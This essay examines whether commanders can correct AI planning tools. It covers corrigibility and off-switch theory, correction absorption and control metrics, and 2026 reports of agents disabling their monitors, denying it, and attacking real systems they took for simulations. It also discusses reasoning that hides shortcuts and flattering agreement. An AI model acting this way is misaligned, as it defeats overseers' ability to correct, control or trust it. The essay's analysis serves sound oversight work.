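Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues that people will have no time to review decisions in the decisive opening battles of future wars. Lacey imagines thousands of drone swarms, each with thousands of drones, fighting alongside millions of software agents that attack and defend computer networks. The situation changes completely every second. If a commander holds up one side's systems to review a decision, the other side's systems can act in that time, and the slower force is destroyed. Lacey concludes that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* similarly suggests that the battlefield may become "untenable for natural-born human cognition".

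The main human contribution would then come before the fighting, in a commander's intent that might run to tens of thousands of pages. AI systems would base every later decision on it, which is why Lacey calls it "humanity's last order". The argument holds even if machines make no better decisions than generals, as long as both sides' systems act faster than people can and neither side trusts the other to wait.

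Lacey limits the claim. In Lacey's view, humans should still decide whether to start a war, although forces must be able to defend themselves without waiting for permission. The argument covers only the opening strikes, after which soldiers may have to fight on the ground if the loser refuses to give up. Lacey also accepts that AI systems may fail in situations outside their training.

Militaries already accept this reasoning for some decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched on that mode. Because an incoming missile may be only seconds away, people mainly decide when to allow automatic fire and under what limits.

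Most operational planning is much slower, because writing plans faster doesn't make trucks, ships and aircrews move faster. Air units receive their orders 12 hours before the flying day begins. Even if they need all 12 hours to prepare, an extra half hour of review doesn't delay them as long as the orders still arrive on time. Many targets also stay where they are. The 13,000 in Iran included 1,450 industrial sites, according to Klare. A new tool is meant to give commanders fresh target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*), but a decision to strike a factory doesn't need to be made that fast. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Iran war also exposed the Pentagon's need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture, and such plans don't need approval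 within seconds.

Commanders can still have good reasons to hurry when the enemy isn't forcing them to. An attack on a headquarters building may depend on surprise, and waiting a day may let the people inside leave. The times below are rough, but they show which decisions fit each argument.

| Decision | Typical time available | What sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Seconds | The missile's flight time |
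| Respond to an AI-run cyberattack or drone swarm | Seconds or less | The speed of the enemy's systems |
| Strike a mobile missile launcher | Minutes | How soon it will move |
| Reassign aircraft after a late change | Hours | Takeoff times |
| Issue a brigade's attack order | About a day | Higher headquarters' timetable |
| Strike a factory | Days or more | The commander's timetable |
| Plan the next 90 days of a campaign | Weeks | The headquarters' own schedule |

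Lacey is right about the top two rows, where a human review would usually come too late. In the bottom three, haste is mostly a choice, though the commander's superior may have made it. Striking a launcher and reassigning aircraft fall in between, and review there depends on how much the staff has checked beforehand. A faster enemy can also shorten the time available. If its staff begins to replan every hour, a brigade may no longer have a day to issue its order. A commander who can't tell how fast the enemy is planning may assume the worst and hurry anyway.

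Even if Lacey is right about the opening battles, people would have time to review the intent, because they would write it in peacetime. At two minutes a page, one officer would need about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read a 20,000-page intent. A team of ten could finish in under two weeks. But Lacey expects teams of people and AI to write it, running thousands of simulations and showing staff officers the most promising options. Like a staff planning a river crossing, those officers would not see how the options were ranked or which alternatives were left out. They would also have to review the document again whenever new weapons or enemy tactics changed it.

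## Whether a correction changes what the AI and the force do

A commander who notices an error, has time to deal with it and overrules the software has met three of the four conditions for a correction. The fourth is that the software produces a different plan and units that have started on the old one stop following it. AI safety researchers have studied for about a decade why software might not change course, mostly with simplified models of an agent and an off switch. Armies have known for much longer that it is hard to redirect a force once it is moving.

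### Why a goal-directed system may resist

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) start with an agent that picks whatever action it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of success, known as a utility function. Such an agent will almost always score higher if it keeps running and keeps its present goal, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off or reprogrammed, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. This holds even if the agent knows its designers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now.

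*Corrigibility* means that a system accepts correction, including changes to its goals, without resisting or working around it. Soares and colleagues set four conditions. The agent must let people alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it and any new agents it creates. In a headquarters, the ban on manipulation probably matters most, because a planning agent can't physically stop the commander from intervening but may write the briefing on which the commander decides.

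One remedy is to give the agent some credit for stopping when told to, but the amount of credit matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planning agent scores 10 if the commander approves its honest draft, and that the commander stops such drafts 30 percent of the time. The agent could instead hide a weakness in an annex, which makes the plan slightly worse and lowers its score by a point but cuts the chance of a stop to 10 percent. Or it could plant an obvious blunder, which also lowers its score by a point and raises the chance of a stop to 90 percent.

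| Credit for being stopped | Honest draft | Buried weakness | Planted blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With no credit, the agent does best by hiding the weakness. With a credit of 20, it does best by provoking the commander into stopping it. It does best by writing an honest draft only when the credit is between 5.5 and about 10.2. For a simple case like this one, Soares and colleagues propose setting the credit equal to the best score the agent could get if nobody stopped it, which is 10 here. The agent then gains nothing by steering the commander either way. But an agent that is indifferent to being stopped also has no reason to keep the stop button working or to make sure the commander's message arrives.

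Soares and colleagues are also skeptical of just adding penalties for deception. The agent still gains from misleading the commander, so it has a reason to search for ways to do so that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never searches for such ways. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

How much of this applies to a planning tool in 2026 is uncertain. According to the paper, simple programs shut down on command, and the problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider the alternatives. Developers also don't write utility functions into language models. But training can still produce a system that pursues a score, as the simulated squads at Fort Irwin did when they earned points for approaching an enemy they never shot. The theory identifies a pressure that designers should look for, but not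 how strong it is in a particular tool.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system can also learn from experience to avoid interruptions, without planning to. *Interruptibility* is the narrower property that a system can be stopped and does not learn or act to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside, because the outdoor work is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. In the robot's records, a turn outside earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the opposite.

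Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Some learning methods already produce such agents. Q-learning rates an action by the best step the agent could take next, so a forced shutdown doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa uses the step that actually followed, even if it was forced, so it needs a small change. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without rating each action, would be easy to make safely interruptible. Developers now train language models largely with methods of that kind.

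This would matter for any planning tool that developers retrain on commanders' past choices. Suppose a commander rejects three river crossings in a row because another brigade has borrowed the bridging engineers. A tool that learns from the rejections may propose fewer crossings even after the engineers return, and nobody will see the plans it no longer drafts. But if the commander rejected the crossings because the plans didn't account for the current, the tool should learn from that. Unlike the robot, whose owners want it to ignore the rain, the planner should ignore some rejections and learn from others, and it can't distinguish them unless somebody records the reason.

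Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle interruptions that people announce in advance, such as a nightly shutdown. In these cases, the agent should prepare so that the stop does as little harm as possible. The same problem arises when the night shift switches off a planning agent halfway through reassigning trucks, since a sudden stop could leave two units expecting the same convoy.

### The off-switch game

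A robot that is uncertain about what people want may have an incentive to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it has only probabilities for the possible values of *U*.

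If the robot waits and the human judges perfectly, the human allows the action whenever *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. The robot then expects E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If it decides alone, it must either act, for an average of E[*U*], or give up, for zero, and it will pick the larger. So:

Value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

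This value can't be negative, because a perfect judge keeps every good outcome and removes every bad one. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose a planning agent estimates that its plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. On average, the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so an agent deciding alone would go ahead. If the agent instead defers to a perfect commander, who approves the plan when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, and a blocked plan is worth 0, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than if the agent decides alone.

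If the commander errs at the same rate *e* on good and bad plans, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*.

| How often the commander errs | Value of deferring to the commander | Gain over deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The gain from asking vanishes when the commander errs 40 percent of the time because the plan is also bad 40 percent of the time. When good and bad plans have equal stakes, the agent benefits from asking only if the commander errs less often than it does. The agent therefore has less reason to ask as its plans improve. If 97 percent of its plans were good, like those of the best tool in the third DASH experiment, asking would help under the same assumption only if the commander erred less than 3 percent of the time.

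An agent has more reason to ask a commander before acting when a bad plan would do more harm. If a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one loses 100, an agent that gives its plan a 97 percent chance of being good gains from asking a commander who errs up to about 24 percent of the time. But the agent's scoring has to include that loss, and an agent that scores a plan on enemy units destroyed may leave it out.

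If a commander approves everything, the agent gets the same result as if it had gone ahead without asking. If the agent also loses something by waiting for the answer, asking makes it worse off. Hurried review and automation bias therefore let bad plans through and also remove a reason for this kind of agent to submit its plans at all.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result, in which the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

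Gain from deferring = σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*

Here *R* measures how steeply the human's approval rises as the plan gets better, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should ask when it is very uncertain and the human is discerning, but not when it is confident and the human presses the button more or less at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes from the model that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let that human switch it off.

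Designers can't solve this by making the software uncertain about everything, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful. The loss grows more steeply when the software has more actions to choose from, as a planner that compares hundreds of courses of action does.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection, using the example of an agent that is told to maximize people's inner satisfaction and left to learn what satisfies them. The agent might learn that drugs do, and would then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It would resist because it was uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether satisfaction was the right thing to maximize. Similarly, an AI planner may be unsure how many casualties a commander will accept but certain that the aim is to take the hill.

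### Training a system to obey

Developers can instead train a model to stop and revise its work whenever an authorized person tells it to, however accurate it estimates that person to be. Poor human review would then make the plans worse, but it wouldn't make the model less obedient.

Obedience can lead to worse results. In the example above, an obedient agent under a commander who errs half the time averages 1 point per plan, when it could have averaged 2 by going ahead. But that assumes the agent is right that 60 percent of its plans are good. If the true figure is 30 percent, going ahead loses an average of 4 points per plan. Obeying the same commander loses only 2, and obeying one who errs a quarter of the time gains half a point. An overconfident agent will reject correction when it most needs it, which is a good argument for obedience even though it sometimes scores lower.

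The off-switch game explains why an agent of a certain design would defer to humans. A trained system has only a tendency to defer, learned from examples, and that tendency may not extend to situations unlike them. Finding out whether it does requires correcting the system and measuring how it responds.

### Accepting a correction and planning around it

A system can formally accept an order and still cancel its effect. Suppose a commander tells a planning agent to drop the main attack in the north. The agent confirms, and its new plan labels an attack in the south as the main one but is otherwise mostly unchanged. The northern force, now called a "supporting effort", keeps nine-tenths of its tanks because the agent still calculates that the north is the best place to win.

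*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this *correction absorption* and lists it among six ways people can lose control of military AI agents. Human subordinates do it too, but a staff usually knows which officers stall, whereas an agent may absorb one correction and carry out the next in full.

Sahoo proposes a *Correction Impact Ratio* to detect it:

Correction Impact Ratio = actual change in behavior ÷ intended change in behavior

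If the commander wanted 100 tanks moved out of the north and the new plan moves 10, the ratio of actual to intended change is 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect. A system would need a ratio of at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as calling off a mission, and at least 0.6 on moderate ones before the military could deploy it.

Staffs could use this ratio for tanks, trucks or flying hours, but it would be harder to use for much of what commanders say, such as "Make it less risky," which gives no number to divide by. The ratio also measures how far behavior moved, not whether it moved the right way, so an agent that moved all 100 tanks from one mined road to another would score 1.

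Sahoo's *irreversibility budget* limits what an agent can set in motion before a person looks again. Each action gets a score from 0, for harmless actions such as reading a database, to 1, for irreversible ones such as transmitting permission to fire. The commander caps the total score, and the agent must pause when it reaches the cap. Drafting a plan would add almost nothing to the total, while sending a warning order, reserving trucks and asking for fuel would each add a little. The budget suits staff work well because small steps like these can commit a brigade before anyone has formally decided.

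A *Control Quality Score* is then set to the lowest of six measures, each running from 0 to 1. The measures are how well the agent interprets instructions, how much effect corrections have, how closely the agent's beliefs match the operator's, how much of the irreversibility budget is left, how recently the two last checked in with each other, and what share of a group of agents is still responding properly. Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they must go into a safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents would enforce these limits so that the agents couldn't get around them by arguing.

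Sahoo follows the score through an imaginary mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing.

| Minute | Event | Lowest measure | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | Effect of corrections | 0.92 | Normal operations |
| 23 | Three drones accept false sensor data planted by the enemy | Match with the operator's beliefs | 0.64 | Closer monitoring |
| 28 | One drone absorbs most of a correction | Match with the operator's beliefs | 0.58 | Reversible actions only |
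| 33 | Commander resets the drone's beliefs | Irreversibility budget left | 0.71 | Closer monitoring |
| 45 | Scheduled check-in | Not given | 0.86 | Normal operations |

At minute 28, the commander orders all the drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere, a ratio of 0.4. The commander then wipes the beliefs that drone had built on the false data, and its ratio on a later test correction is 0.88.

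The thresholds are proposals and the numbers are invented, and Sahoo says the measures still need calibrating against real systems. The scenario's results also depend heavily on small choices. At minute 28, Sahoo divides the ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, which is above the level that would alert the commander. The belief measure triggers the restriction instead. At minute 0, however, the arithmetic implies a target of 1. With that target at minute 28, the measure for the absorbed correction would have been 0.40, by far the lowest of the measures and on the edge of a stricter level of control. The restriction Sahoo imposes might not have helped much, because pointing a sensor at the wrong place is reversible.

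Taking the lowest of six measures can also hide several moderate weaknesses. If all six measures are 0.82, the score is 0.82, which allows normal operations. If the measures were successive conditions for a correction, like the four links in this reference's chain, the chance of passing all six would be about 0.30. They don't work quite that way, but a commander still shouldn't read a score of 0.82 as an 82 percent chance of being obeyed.

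An enemy might plant odd data to lower the score, so that the safeguards restrict agents that were working properly. Sahoo calls this *denial-of-governance*. A headquarters that relied on its planning agents would slow down just when the enemy wanted it to. Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret, but then the commander might not know why the software had stopped either.

### What agents did in 2026

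In 2026, two companies published cases in which their own agents went beyond what people had authorized. The cases did not involve military planning or show an agent refusing a direct order to stop.

In October, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the systems that monitored them for misbehavior. Both were doing ordinary coding work and considered whether to leave the monitoring alone, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). They read routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent then denied to its user that it had done so. OpenAI called this possibly "benign" over-persistence and said it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not worked out whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade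 monitoring.

An agent could stretch many of a headquarters' instructions in this way. For example, an order to keep radio silence is meant to hide the brigade from the enemy, but an agent that applied it to everything might also stop sending warnings to its own commander. Whatever the agent's motive, the commander would lose the chance to correct it. The false denial is more troubling, because an officer who wants to know whether a correction has taken effect will naturally ask the agent, so somebody has to be able to check in another way.

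Anthropic reported in September on four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to that mistake. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

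One model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking in reruns where Anthropic had made it clearer that the target was real. It acknowledged more readily that it might be doing real harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This resembles an absorbed correction, except that the new information came from edited evidence rather than a person's order.

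These incidents matter to armies because a headquarters has good reason to train on the same software it would use in war. If someone forgets to remove the line describing an exercise, a planning agent could treat a real operation as practice. An unnoticed live connection in an exercise system could also send practice orders to real units. The agent couldn't rely on realistic details to tell whether an operation was real, because good military exercises include them, and Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests commonly do too.

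Newer models misbehave less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors about 30 percent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model across more than 54,000 simulated internal tasks. Yet one of the two agents in OpenAI's October disclosure ran on GPT-6 Astra. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. It collects only such cases, so it can't show how common they are.

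Using one AI to monitor another only partly solves the problem. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior.

These agents were finishing the job, and supervision or other people's property was an obstacle. None of them seems to have been protecting itself in the way that Soares and colleagues feared. In a headquarters, where staffs prize finishing the job, an agent that disregards such obstacles may be a more realistic danger than one that protects itself.

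### Obedience and flattery

An AI can also fail a commander by agreeing too readily. Suppose a planning agent estimates that the enemy's reserve will reach the river in six hours, and the commander says it will take twelve. A flattering agent changes its estimate to twelve and plans on that figure, so the commander can't discover the mistake if twelve is wrong. An agent that accepts correction also plans on twelve hours, as ordered, but it reports that its own estimate is still six and explains why.

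A planning agent's agreement is useful to a commander only if the agent could have disagreed. If each gets a yes-or-no question about the enemy right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will be right about 94 percent of the time when they agree. If the agent just repeats the commander's view, they will always agree but still be right only 80 percent of the time, so the commander will feel surer without being more likely to be right.

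Sahoo's rules mostly get this right. An agent that disagrees with the operator's assessment must flag the difference and show its evidence. If the operator explicitly overrides it, the agent must defer unless doing so would break a built-in safety rule. But the Control Quality Score undermines these rules because its belief measure is highest when the agent's confidence exactly matches the operator's. An agent that echoed every opinion would get full marks on that measure. In the drone scenario, the commander was right to dismiss the target because it was false. Had it been real, the same belief reset would still have raised the score, while the drones ignored an enemy in front of them.

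A staff would do better to measure the agent's obedience by what it does and its honesty by what it reports. To test for flattery, the staff could express displeasure at a forecast without giving any new information, then check whether the forecast changes. At the staff college, a predicted loss of combat power grew after officers told the agent to assume weaker artillery, as it should have. If it had grown only because a colonel had shown displeasure, nobody should have trusted either the original number or the revised one.

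### Stopping the planner does not stop the plan

Switching off the software that wrote a plan does not stop a truck driver who has already left to carry it out. After a brigade issues its order, its battalions write their own orders from it, companies start to move, and the artillery receives a list of targets and times. To change the plan, the commander then has to correct people, some of whom are out of radio contact.

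A correction has to reach everyone it affects, because one that reaches only part of the force can be worse than either the old plan or the new one. Suppose each of 12 companies has a 95 percent chance of receiving a new order and understanding it in time, and that these chances are independent. All 12 will then get it only 54 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least one company carries on with the old plan while its neighbors follow the new one, and it may walk into artillery fire that the new plan rescheduled.

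The units also depend on each other's timing. If three battalions cross one bridge at hourly intervals and the commander holds back the first for 90 minutes, the second arrives while the first is still waiting. Someone then has to delay the other two battalions, the guns covering them and the fuel convoy behind them. A human staff that built the plan remembers many of these links. If an agent built it, they may be recorded mainly in the agent's files. Switching the agent off removes the easiest way of finding them, so a commander might have to keep using a planner that nobody trusts in order to abandon its plan safely.

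### Berlin, August 1, 1914

A famous attempt to redirect a plan already under way took place on August 1, 1914, the day Germany ordered its army to mobilize. Kaiser Wilhelm II, the supreme commander, had just signed the order. Its two sentences, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, told the army and navy to make ready according to their existing plans and set August 2 as the first day of mobilization. Those plans sent most of the army west, against France.

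Then Berlin took a report of some vague words from the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, to mean that Germany could fight Russia alone. As HistoryNet recounts, the Kaiser called back Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, who was carrying the signed order, and told him to march the whole army east. Moltke replied, "Your Majesty, it cannot be done. The deployment of millions cannot be improvised." He said that the arrangements had taken a year of work and that an army sent east without them would be a mob with no supplies.

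Moltke had in mind 11,000 trains scheduled to pass at ten-minute intervals, according to a narrative account quoted by Chicago Boyz (2018). On a single track, they would take 76 days to pass, so the planners had to run many lines at once, each serving the same armies. The Kaiser answered bitterly that Moltke's uncle, who had led Prussia's armies to victory over Austria and France, would have given a different answer, but the Kaiser had no way to show that Moltke was wrong.

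General Hermann von Staabs had run the General Staff's railway section. According to the historian Barbara Tuchman, Moltke's remark angered him so much that he wrote a book after the war to prove the army could have turned east. But Weapons and Warfare says that one chapter of some 25 pages argues that the western deployment could have been changed, and does so in general terms, without details from the existing plan for an eastern deployment. The book's main purpose was to clear the railway staff of blame for the attack on France. Wilhelm Groener, who was in charge of the field railways in August 1914, would have had to carry out the change.

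So the dispute remains open, though some of it depends on whether the question is about redirecting the army or stopping it. Turning the whole army around, with its food, ammunition and horses, may well have been impossible in the time. Stopping it was much easier, and the Kaiser held it for a few hours. He insisted that troops should not enter Luxembourg until he had heard from his cousin, King George V. When the King's telegram showed that there had been a misunderstanding, the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked (Historydraft, *Wrong Information*).

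The Kaiser asked for the change before the first official day of mobilization, when moving trains were a smaller obstacle than they would be a week later. But he had no alternative plan ready to use, and no adviser other than Moltke who could judge whether one was possible.

Planning software might have helped with both. A program that can rework an air schedule in minutes could probably have produced a timetable for the east overnight, or shown where it failed. It could not have moved the stores already in the west. And a planner eager to please would have said yes to the Kaiser at once, even though the British offer the Kaiser was relying on did not exist. Moltke's refusal kept a misread telegram from sending the army east with France behind it, but it also left the Kaiser with no choice except the plan Moltke had brought.

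## Measures that keep the power to override effective

A second railway planner with a current timetable for the east could have told the Kaiser whether Moltke was right. A modern commander can arrange such a second opinion before a crisis. Officers and researchers have proposed measures for all four conditions of a correction but have tested very few in a working headquarters. Most of the measures take up officers' time, which commanders adopted the software to save.

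### Helping a staff notice errors

The easiest measure is for officers to sketch their own plan before they open the AI's. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking a problem through before "running it by" a model. A rough sketch might take half an hour, and it gives the staff something to compare with the AI's plan. If the main attack goes south in the sketch and north in the AI's plan, someone has to explain the difference. The evidence for this measure is indirect. The staff college officers who overruled their AI agent had written their own plans first. But the War College organizers also discouraged their team from using Donovan at the outset, and the team still clung to Donovan's plan. Delaying use of the AI may not help unless officers write something down in the meantime.

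A sketch won't reveal reports that intelligence software has left out, so someone also has to look through the discarded pile. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports a day, checking 200 discarded ones daily would take about 100 hours a month and turn up about three that mattered. Planting test reports would take less time. If officers slip 50 important-looking reports into the stream and the software shows 45 of them, they can estimate its miss rate the same day. The estimate will be too low if the planted reports resemble those the software already handles well, so some random checking is still worthwhile.

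Traceable data would link each claim in a plan to the record behind it and the date someone last checked that record. At Minab, this would have shown reviewers that they were relying on old information. But officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence in that case, so the date probably needs to come with a rule, such as a ban on striking any target whose record nobody has checked for a year. Rechecking records would take a lot of staff time. Forty analysts would need about four weeks to recheck the 13,000 targets that the Pentagon counted in Iran, at half an hour per target.

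A second model or a human team can also argue against the plan, but this helps less when the first tool rarely produces faulty plans. Suppose a critic catches two-thirds of faulty plans but also objects to 10 percent of sound ones. If 30 plans in 100 are faulty, it raises about 27 objections, and 20 of them are right. If only three in 100 are faulty, it raises about 12, and only two are right. Officers who find that five objections in six are wrong will soon stop reading them.

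The critic also needs its own sources. Two models working from the same outdated record would both have mistaken the school for a naval base, whereas a human team could have phoned someone to check. In *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Eric Wismar, a National Guard chaplain, says that AI "red teams", which play the enemy, outperform those led by instructors, but the article gives no test results.

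### Whether an explanation can be trusted

Explanations are a popular remedy, and some military evidence supports them. In the Israeli targeting experiments, explanations reduced aversion to the algorithm and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its advice, according to the abstract that Schneier reprints. A commenter on Schneier's post describes the added information as three points of source data. If that is correct, the result supports showing officers source data, which they can check against other evidence. It is weaker support for showing them a rationale, which is a model's own written account of why it chose something. Reducing aversion also helps only when the advice is good.

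A rationale can leave out what drove the output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety card. Words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

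If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. The experiment was small, and Google used none of it in a released model. But an army could make the same mistake by retraining a planning tool to write the explanations that commanders like.

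Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. Even at the end of Google's run, it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese science explainer, describes two experiments from 2025 that together also suggest the reasoning is useful but incomplete. OpenAI found that a monitor watching only a model's actions caught 60 percent of attempts to cheat on coding tests, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent. Anthropic slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match, its reasoning disclosed the hint only a quarter of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average about 1.4 times as long as reasoning that disclosed it. Both findings concern old models, but an officer shouldn't take a long, careful-looking explanation as a sign of honesty.

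A staff can test a rationale by changing the fact it relies on. For example, a tool might recommend the southern crossing because the northern bridge can't carry tanks. The staff tells it that engineers have strengthened the bridge, then runs it ten times. If it still picks the south nine times, the bridge wasn't the deciding reason. There may be another good reason, which the staff can ask for and test too. Ten reruns take little time when each draft takes seconds, and the staff college officers did much the same when they changed the assumption about artillery.

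### Setting aside time

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, distinguish control that people exercise before a problem arises from control they exercise during it. They explain that deciding early leaves more time to think, while deciding late gives people better information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute. They also warn against handing someone a decision without enough time or information to make it, because that person never has control but becomes the scapegoat for a badly designed system.

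A minimum review period would stop a headquarters from rushing its own officers. The commander might require at least 20 minutes of review before anyone approves a draft brigade order. But if a new draft arrives every 15 minutes, a single reviewer on a 12-hour shift will finish 36 of the 48 and leave 12 waiting. The commander then has to add reviewers or ask for fewer drafts. Otherwise officers will let the review time run on one draft while they read another, and the log will record full reviews that did not happen.

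Some decisions need a longer wait than others. A brigade could sort its decisions beforehand by how hard they are to undo, as in this invented example.

| Decision | What undoing it involves | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Redraft a plan | A few minutes of computing | None |
| Reserve trucks | Releasing them to other units | Logistics officer |
| Send a warning order | Battalions stop and repack | Operations officer |
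| Begin a river crossing | Recovering units from the far bank | Commander, after full review |
| Fire on a building | Impossible | Commander, after a fresh check of the target data |

The categories shift as an operation proceeds, so someone has to keep the list up to date. Trucks are easy to release until they drive off, and a dozen small commitments can together make a plan hard to abandon. Sahoo's irreversibility budget addresses this second problem. The list lets the staff move quickly on the top rows and take more time over the bottom ones.

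### Making officers willing to overrule the software

Wilcox and Metcalf want the Army to "break models in training" so that planners see them fail. An instructor could give the tool an old bridge survey and let students follow its plan until the tanks can't cross the river. Kahn and colleagues think the training West Point cadets receive makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but they say they can't prove it. Officers who see only failures may learn to reject everything the tool suggests, so in some exercises the tool should be right and the staff wrong.

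Planted errors can keep officers alert after their training ends. A headquarters adds a known fault to a few drafts and counts how many the staff catches. If a tool produces one faulty plan in 100, planting faults in five others would give the staff six to find, so their checks would find a fault more often. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The count would also measure the share of errors people miss, a figure that neither the Fort Polk captains nor the Air Force has published. If a staff catches 40 of 50 planted faults, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 70 and 90 percent. A planted fault could survive into a real order, so an officer outside the review would have to keep a list and remove every one. A cautious commander might plant faults only in exercises, where staffs may search harder than they would in war.

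Officers who overrule the software also need protection when they turn out to be wrong. An officer who rejects plans that seem 60 percent likely to be seriously flawed may be acting sensibly, but about four in ten of the rejected plans will be sound. If the army punishes officers for those rejections, they will overrule the software only when they are certain. The army could instead judge them by what they knew at the time, as commanders should under mission command when a subordinate makes an honest mistake.

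If rejecting a plan requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, a tired officer will accept it. A headquarters could instead ask for one sentence of justification for either decision. Protections like this will sometimes excuse poor judgment, and nobody seems to have tested whether they change how often officers overrule software.

### Making a correction take effect

The simplest safeguard is that a model can draft orders for people to review but can't send them. Wei and Shu (2026) call this *non-self-execution* in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. The delay can be short. The brigade at Fort Polk got its warning order out within an hour with people still sending it. But the safeguard depends on how carefully the sender checks the order, so it also needs the measures for noticing errors and making time.

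Stop orders need rehearsal as much as attacks do. Halfway through an exercise, the commander could cancel the main attack and time how long the last company takes to stop. Rehearsals would show whether units confirm that they have understood, which makes a large difference. In the earlier example of 12 companies, each with a 95 percent chance of getting a new order, all 12 got it 54 percent of the time. If the headquarters resends the order to any company that hasn't confirmed, and the second attempt is just as reliable, that rises to:

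(1 − 0.05²)¹² ≈ 0.97

This assumes that the two attempts fail independently. An enemy jamming a company's radio will probably block both, so the rehearsal should include a messenger. The rehearsal also takes up exercise time that the brigade could spend practicing the attack.

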